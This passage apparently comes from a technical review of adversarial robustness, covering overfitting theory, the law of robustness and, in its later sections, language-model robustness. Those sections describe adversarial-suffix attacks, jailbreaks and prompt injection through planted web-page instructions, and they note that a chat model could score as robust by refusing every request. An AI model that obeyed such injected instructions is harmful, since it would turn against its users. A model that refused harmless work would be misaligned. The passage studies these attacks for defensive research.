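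In the unit square with radius 0.01, the third term for an exact fit is about $0.37\sigma^2$ with 1,000 training points and $2.3\sigma^2$ with 10,000. If the fit may miss each target by up to $2\sigma$, the term with 10,000 points falls to about $0.045\sigma^2$.

To prove that this term is unavoidable, let the true function be zero everywhere, so that the training targets are pure noise. A model that fits target $i$ to within $\delta$ then has an error of at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$ at that training point. The attacker moves the test input onto whichever reachable training point has the largest error. This holds for any model and training method, so a better architecture can't remove the term.

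The harm from the third term depends on the tolerance $\delta$. If $\delta$ exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the term is negligible and the method can be as robust as any other. But the largest of 10,000 Gaussian errors is only about $4.3\sigma$, so a model with that much tolerance need not fit the noise. If $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, the term grows in proportion to $nr^d$ while few training points are within reach. Once about one point is typically within reach, the term no longer shrinks towards zero. Later it grows like $\log(nr^d)$, so always predicting zero eventually becomes more robust than fitting the data.

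The critical radius is therefore about $n^{-1/d}$, which rises quickly with dimension. With 50,000 examples it is 0.0045 in two dimensions, 0.66 in 26 (the estimated effective dimension of CIFAR-10 images) and 0.996 in 3,072 (their number of pixel values). The usual attack radius of 0.031 is far below the last two figures. Peng and Yang are right that no network can fit noise this closely and be optimally robust at every radius, but their bound explains little of the fragility of image classifiers. They acknowledge that high dimension reduces the harm.

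Their simulations use one input variable, a setting where the effect is strong. They drew 80 noisy points from the curve $x^3-x$ between −2 and 2, with a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Error without attack | Error at radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial smoother, no exact fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, adjusted to within 0.91 of every target | 0.072 | 0.203 |
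| The same, adjusted to within 0.30 of every target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Smoother with a kernel that forces an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest training point | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest two-layer network that fits exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training points, so their errors are the same without an attack. Under attack, fitting the training labels more closely gives much larger errors. The neural network predicted poorly even without an attack, so its overfitting was not benign. Its errors also varied widely between repetitions.

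On another curve, with an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points reduced the ordinary smoother's error from 0.191 to 0.121. But it raised the error of the smoother that fits exactly from 1.233 to 2.246, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars, using 300 for training. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, its ordinary error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack (robust error) more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30 and robust error at epoch 20. With seven inputs, robust error increased less, as the theory predicts. The attack could change each continuous input by a tenth of its range, which is enough to change a car's real fuel economy, so even a perfect model would have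 some robust error, but this can't explain the increase during training.

### Adversarial training that overfits benignly

Fitting wrong labels does not always cost robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every label, including wrong ones, and still have nearly the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial error. Each input is $y\mu$ plus independent noise in every coordinate, where $y$ is the true class and $\mu$ is a fixed vector. A small share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong in both training and test data, so no classifier can be expected to have an error much below $\eta$. If the length of $\mu$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt d$, both errors approach $\eta$ as the dimension increases. (For ℓ∞ attacks and others with a norm above ℓ2, the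 radius has to satisfy a further limit.)

The two results assume different distances between training examples. Sanyal and colleagues assume that most inputs have a mislabelled training example within the attacker's reach. Chen and colleagues assume a dimension of at least about $n^2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, which puts all the examples far apart. With 50 training examples, that is about 10,000 dimensions, and two examples of the same class are about 141 apart. The ℓ2 attacker in their experiments can move an input by only 0.1.

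Hao and Zhang's result is a closer comparison, since it also concerns linear models with more parameters than examples. In their regression problem, the model had to fit the label noise using directions with a small total variance, which required large weights. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the total variance is about $d$, far larger than $n$, so small weights are enough to memorise a wrong label. Such a large variance would overwhelm a fixed signal, but Chen and colleagues let the signal $\mu$ grow with the dimension. They also assume that few labels are wrong and that the attack is too weak to prevent an exact fit.

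In the simulations, 10% of the labels were wrong and training error always reached zero. When $\mu$ had length $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, both errors fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension increased. When its length was $d^{0.2}$, they fell at first and then rose. Two-layer networks showed similar trends. On photographs, however, adversarial training past the best epoch reduces robustness. The number of training images is also much larger than the dimension there, rather than much smaller than its square root.

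### The law of robustness

The spikes in an exact fit make the function steep. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope of a function, as the largest ratio of the change in its output to the ℓ2 change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data without a large Lipschitz constant. Let the targets lie between −1 and 1 and have noise variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\tau$, then with high probability, up to constants and logarithms,

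$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can usually fit $n$ targets exactly, but its Lipschitz constant must then be of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping the constant at order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The theorem assumes that the weights are not enormous, that a small change in them changes the function only slightly, and that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Under this condition, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over most of the data:

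$$\mathbb P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 satisfy it with a moderate constant $c$. If $d=3{,}072$ and $c=L=1$, the function's output differs from its average by 0.1 or more with probability below one in two million.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1:

1. Fix one function before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it has to equal +1 at about half of the points and −1 at the others. Because the function is nearly constant, at least one of these values is very rare, with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
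2. The function has to take this rare value at about half of the $n$ points, so the probability that it fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. Among $N$ such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large, or $e^{\log N-nd/L^2}$.
4. A model with $p$ parameters, each stored to limited precision, can represent only about $e^p$ different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them can fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

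CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Without the factor $\tau/\sigma$, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 3.9 for one with 10 million and 1 for one with 154 million. Halving the constant requires four times as many parameters.

These numbers are not real lower bounds for CIFAR-10. If 1% of the labels in a two-class version were wrong, $\sigma$ would be about 0.2, and an exact fit would have $\tau/\sigma=\sigma$. The bound for 10 million parameters would then fall from 3.9 to 0.8. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes the original theorem with a factor of 1/512 in front, which reduces the bound much further. That version also requires $n\tau^2$ to be at least $9^4$ times a logarithm that depends on the desired certainty. With 50,000 examples and 95% certainty, $\tau$ must be at least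 0.82, which is possible only if the labels are almost random.

Photographs also don't fill all 3,072 dimensions. With 26 effective dimensions, $nd$ is 1.3 million, which is fewer parameters than most image networks have. If 26 is the right dimension to use, the law hardly restricts those networks. Bubeck and Sellke expect some effective dimension to replace $d$, and prove this for certain curved surfaces.

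They nevertheless compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and call the comparison highly speculative. There, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters, which is closer than the 10,000 or so suggested by counting training examples. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had. The wide range of possible dimensions makes the prediction hard to test. The experiments also measured ℓ∞ robust accuracy on new images, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 slopes.

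### Why more parameters are not enough

The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. A smooth model with $nd$ parameters may exist, but a model of that size need not be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, which takes $n(d+1)$ parameters. Training may find a very different solution. In Hao and Zhang's regression problem, the robust risk explodes even with vastly more parameters than examples. They present their theorem as a refutation of the conjecture that large, benignly overfitted models would be robust, which some people had taken the law to suggest.

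A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a model is easy to attack, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere, even where no test input can fall. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the training data exactly while its average squared slope is exponentially small. In high dimensions, the steep parts can be confined to spikes that an attacker limited to small perturbations almost never reaches.

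The law of robustness doesn't apply to a model whose training loss stays at or above the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping achieves this and works well in practice for adversarial training. Distilling the model into a smaller network doesn't get around the law, because it applies to the smaller network too.

They called the relation between the law and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up. They first show that if a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ has mean squared training error $\hat R$, the gap between its robust test error and its robust training error at ℓ2 radius $\rho$ is at least

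$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

The reason is that no model's test error can be below the noise variance, whereas a smooth model that fits the training data also has a low robust training error. With $\sigma^2=0.04$, an exact fit, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.03. With $L=4$, the formula is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A model can therefore have a large gap by this formula and still be robust, because the gap comes from low training error rather than high test error.

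More and colleagues then combine this with limits on the number of functions of a given smoothness. In their general analysis, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which extended the law to arbitrary bounded data. Ignoring unknown constants, the bound for CIFAR-10 is 1.0035 with 3,072 dimensions and 1.5 with 26, so it grows extremely slowly with more data.

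For functions with a limited robust loss, the paper's bound also depends on the attack radius, and the paper concludes that robustness changes the law at this finer scale. But a function with a limited robust loss also has a limited ordinary loss, so the stronger, radius-zero version of the bound applies to it too. The dependence on the radius therefore seems to come from the proof. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments, so how model size affects robust error on new data is still an open problem.

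### When larger models are less robust

Linear regression is simple enough that the effect of model size can be calculated directly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) did this in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, for independent Gaussian inputs, noisy targets and an ℓ2 attacker. They let the number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio.

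Even with unlimited data, accuracy and robustness conflict in this problem. When the noise and the true signal are equally strong and the attack radius is 0.5, the true weights have an ordinary risk of 1 and a robust risk of 2.05, in units of the noise variance. Multiplying all the weights by 0.52 raises the ordinary risk to 1.23 but lowers the robust risk to its minimum of 1.76, because an attack changes the prediction less when the weights are smaller. The true function depends on the perturbed inputs, so the attack also changes the true output. This source of conflict is different from the fitted noise in Hao and Zhang's theorem.

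With limited data, adversarial training produces a double-descent curve as model size grows, and the position of the peak depends on the attack radius. The lowest risk occurs before the peak, in a model below the interpolation threshold. Risk rises as the model grows past that size, and although it falls again after the peak, it never returns to its minimum. This is consistent with the law of robustness, because if a small model doesn't fit the noise, its function doesn't have to be steep.

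The amount of data also determines whether adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training lowers the ordinary risk compared with standard training when there are more parameters than examples, much as a penalty on large weights would, but raises it when there are many more examples than parameters. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in their image experiments.

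## Language models trained until they fit their examples, and their robustness

Language models rarely fit their pretraining data. They process most of this huge, varied text only once or a few times, and the loss stays well above zero, partly because many different words could follow any passage. Pythia 160M, for example, still gets most tokens wrong. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks it attempts, come later and often use much smaller datasets that a model can fit completely.

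Two experiments took these later stages to an extreme, and both improved the models' output on new prompts. The experiments measured text quality and mathematical accuracy, but not resistance to attack. The evidence on robustness comes from other studies, which compare models of different sizes or give the same model more time to reason.

### Near-zero loss on 2,000 passages

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned language models on 2,000 passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. The passages were 256 tokens each, or about 512,000 tokens in total, whereas the Pythia models were pretrained on roughly 300 billion.

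The models then continued 300 news, encyclopedia and fiction texts by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Ordinary language models tend to repeat the same sentence over and over when they generate text this way. Human raters compared each continuation with the original text. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the model's version or found it equally good. It also gives the models' perplexity on the openings of the texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so lower values mean better predictions.

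| Model | Perplexity, before → after hyperfitting | Preferred or equally good, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 245 → 467 | 4.9% → 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 → 545 | 17.1% → 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 → 389 | 25.6% → 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 → 255 | 34.4% → 52.4% |

Greedy decoding is a weak baseline. A common alternative is to sample from the more probable tokens, which reduces repetition without extra training. With sampling, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 38.5%, which reduces hyperfitting's advantage from 17 points to about four. On texts half as long, the hyperfitted model and the original with sampling both scored about 50%. For DeepSeek, hyperfitting's advantage over sampling was larger, almost ten points on the longer texts.

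Even with this much overfitting, fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. When the researchers blocked such copying, the raters' judgements hardly changed.

Perplexity got worse because the models became overconfident. On the original texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave its top-ranked next token an average probability of 74%, up from 48%. Suppose a model gives three candidate words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and sharpening changes these to 87%, 11% and 2%. If the third word comes next, the loss rises from 1.6 to 3.9, even though the ranking is the same. Similarly, the validation loss of Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network rose while its validation error fell.

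However, sharpening alone can't explain the better text, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, and sharpening doesn't change which word that is. Hyperfitting must also have changed how the model ranks words. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesise that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank suitable words highest.

The outcome also varied a lot between training runs. Shuffling the same 2,000 passages changed about 30% of the model's top choices. Training on news instead of fiction raised the raters' average approval from 41% to 66%, and the news model did better even on fiction. It is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the news text, because only one model was trained on each data set and the order of the passages affects the results so much.

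Hyperfitting is only weak evidence about training past the point of fitting the data, because repetition decreased after a few epochs, while the training loss was still falling. Grokking comes after a long period at low loss, so Carlsson and colleagues treat the two as separate phenomena. Attacks that measure a hyperfitted model's robustness will also need to check for gradient masking, because the model's predictions are so confident.

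### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, continued training long after the model had learned its task. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on one maths problem. At each step the model wrote 1,024 solutions, and each received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. The update then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

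Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on another single problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The model could already do most of that problem before training and mainly had trouble with the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.7.

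Accuracy on the training problem reached nearly 100% within 100 steps, but accuracy on the benchmarks kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 of training on the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 of training on a geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages. Its solutions to new problems were still readable, and 74% of its MATH500 solutions were correct.

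The model kept learning from a problem it had already solved because it still made occasional mistakes. The method compares solutions in groups of eight. If all eight are right, they get the same reward and the rewards produce no update. If one is wrong, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrong solution gets a weight of $(0-0.875)/0.33\approx-2.6$ and each right one gets about $+0.4$. A separate term in the loss kept causing these mistakes by encouraging varied output. Without this term, the model improved little after step 150.

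Training accuracy was therefore just below 100%, and the rare mistakes had a strong effect. The model also wrote new solutions at every step, about 1.9 million by step 1,860. An image classifier in the terminal phase sees the same images with the same labels repeatedly, so the two kinds of late improvement may have little in common. Grokking is also a poor comparison, because it depends strongly on weight decay, which made almost no difference here.

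### How much of the gain is better mathematics

Much of the improvement came from formatting. Before training, only about 60% of the model's responses on MATH500 contained a final answer in the form the grader required. Wang and colleagues ran the same training with a reward for any answer in that form, right or wrong. MATH500 accuracy rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when training on the sail problem rewarded correct answers. Formatting alone can account for about four-fifths of the gain on that benchmark and two-thirds of the gain on the six-benchmark average.

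The late gains are harder to explain this way, because the share of correctly formatted responses had already reached 97% at step 60. From then until step 1,860, MATH500 accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%, or 21 more problems out of 500. The improvement is modest, and the researchers chose the checkpoints for their main results by benchmark scores, which may slightly exaggerate it.

The model evidently had the ability to solve most of these problems before training. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter version raised MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem gave 79.2%.

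Fitting a wrong answer was harmful. MATH500 accuracy reached only 57.0% when the stored answer was 4, which the model could learn to give, but 64.4% when it was an implausibly large number that the model never guessed. With the large number, the model never received a reward and so had nothing to fit, and the result was about the same as training only for varied output.

The long late rise also did not appear in every model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to worsen before step 200 in almost every set-up, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 began to worsen after about 100 steps on one problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all 1,209 problems, benchmark accuracy stopped improving before training accuracy levelled off, so there was no later phase to observe.

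A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked better still. These gains alone don't show whether accuracy keeps rising after the model has mastered its one problem.

### Model size and robustness

Attacks on text need a different limit from attacks on images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, as a pixel can. One option is to let the attacker add a short string of tokens that doesn't change the correct answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used such attacks to test whether larger language models are more robust. Their main measure is the attack success rate among correctly classified texts, so a classifier with 95% standard accuracy and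 a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 76%.

The study fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of those tasks. Each model trained for three epochs on 20,000 examples. The main attack used gradients to search for a string of ten tokens that changed the model's answer.

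Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But it succeeded more often against a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when models decided which of two words was longer. Among image models, Zimmerli and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from size, though against very different attacks.

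Standard accuracy did not predict these differences well. On the spam task, even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unaltered messages correctly, so the larger models had almost no room to improve, but their robustness varied considerably.

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful questions, which a model is supposed to refuse, and found that robustness rose with every increase in size. But these models had already received safety training, and the researchers think that larger models learn more from it. Size by itself may even be associated with less robustness. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of attempts to make chat models break their safety rules, in which models with more pretraining computation were less resistant.

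### Adversarial training without a loss of accuracy

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers adversarially, in repeated rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Assemble 1,000 training examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are unaltered. Recent attacks and those with a high loss are more likely to be included.
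3. Train on these examples, save the model and start the next round.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total.

Adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on unaltered texts, whereas it normally makes image classifiers less accurate. A likely reason is that the added string contains nothing useful, so a text classifier can learn to ignore it without losing accuracy. In the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker changes the features that the most accurate classifier relies on.

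Tests that moved the string are consistent with this explanation. After training against strings at the end of the text, larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, and smaller models did so less well, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned to discount unusual text near the end, which is much narrower than general robustness.

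Robustness kept improving from round to round, with no sign of the late decline that Rice and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the text classifier trained on each attacked text about four times on average, since each round added 200 new attacked texts and made about 800 draws from the pool. Rice and colleagues attacked and trained on every CIFAR-10 image 200 times. The language model experiment therefore doesn't test whether robustness falls after many passes over the same fine-tuning data.

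It also leaves open how much adversarial training worsens a chat model in other ways. A chat model, unlike a classifier, can refuse to answer. It could become perfectly robust by refusing every request, much like the image classifier that calls everything a frog. Howe and colleagues' chat-model test contains only harmful questions, so such a model would get a perfect score. Researchers also have to count how many harmless requests the model refuses and test its general ability, before and after adversarial training. Stable accuracy on spam and film reviews can't replace either measurement.

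More computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender. For a given model size, doubling the computation spent on both adversarial training and the attack raises the attack's success rate. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse, but this depends on the trend continuing well beyond the model sizes they trained.

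### More time to reason

A model can also use more computation by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models which had no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

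The attacks succeeded less often when the models did more reasoning, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. More reasoning also makes these models more accurate on ordinary problems, so accuracy and robustness improve together. This is consistent with the trade-off from adversarial training, because the model's weights stay the same and only the amount of computation per answer changes.

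However, more reasoning did not reduce the attacker's success rate on requests for harmful information, where the attacker could often find a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague one. In some other tests, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker may also target the reasoning itself, for example by getting the model to cut it short.

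Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust with more reasoning when attackers could not access that reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra step could reveal something the attacker wants, even if the final answer is safe. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one step does is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

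Extra reasoning seems to improve robustness most when combined with training on attacked data. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. The paper proposes that a model can reason well about an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. If so, even light fine-tuning on attacked examples should make each additional unit of reasoning more effective.
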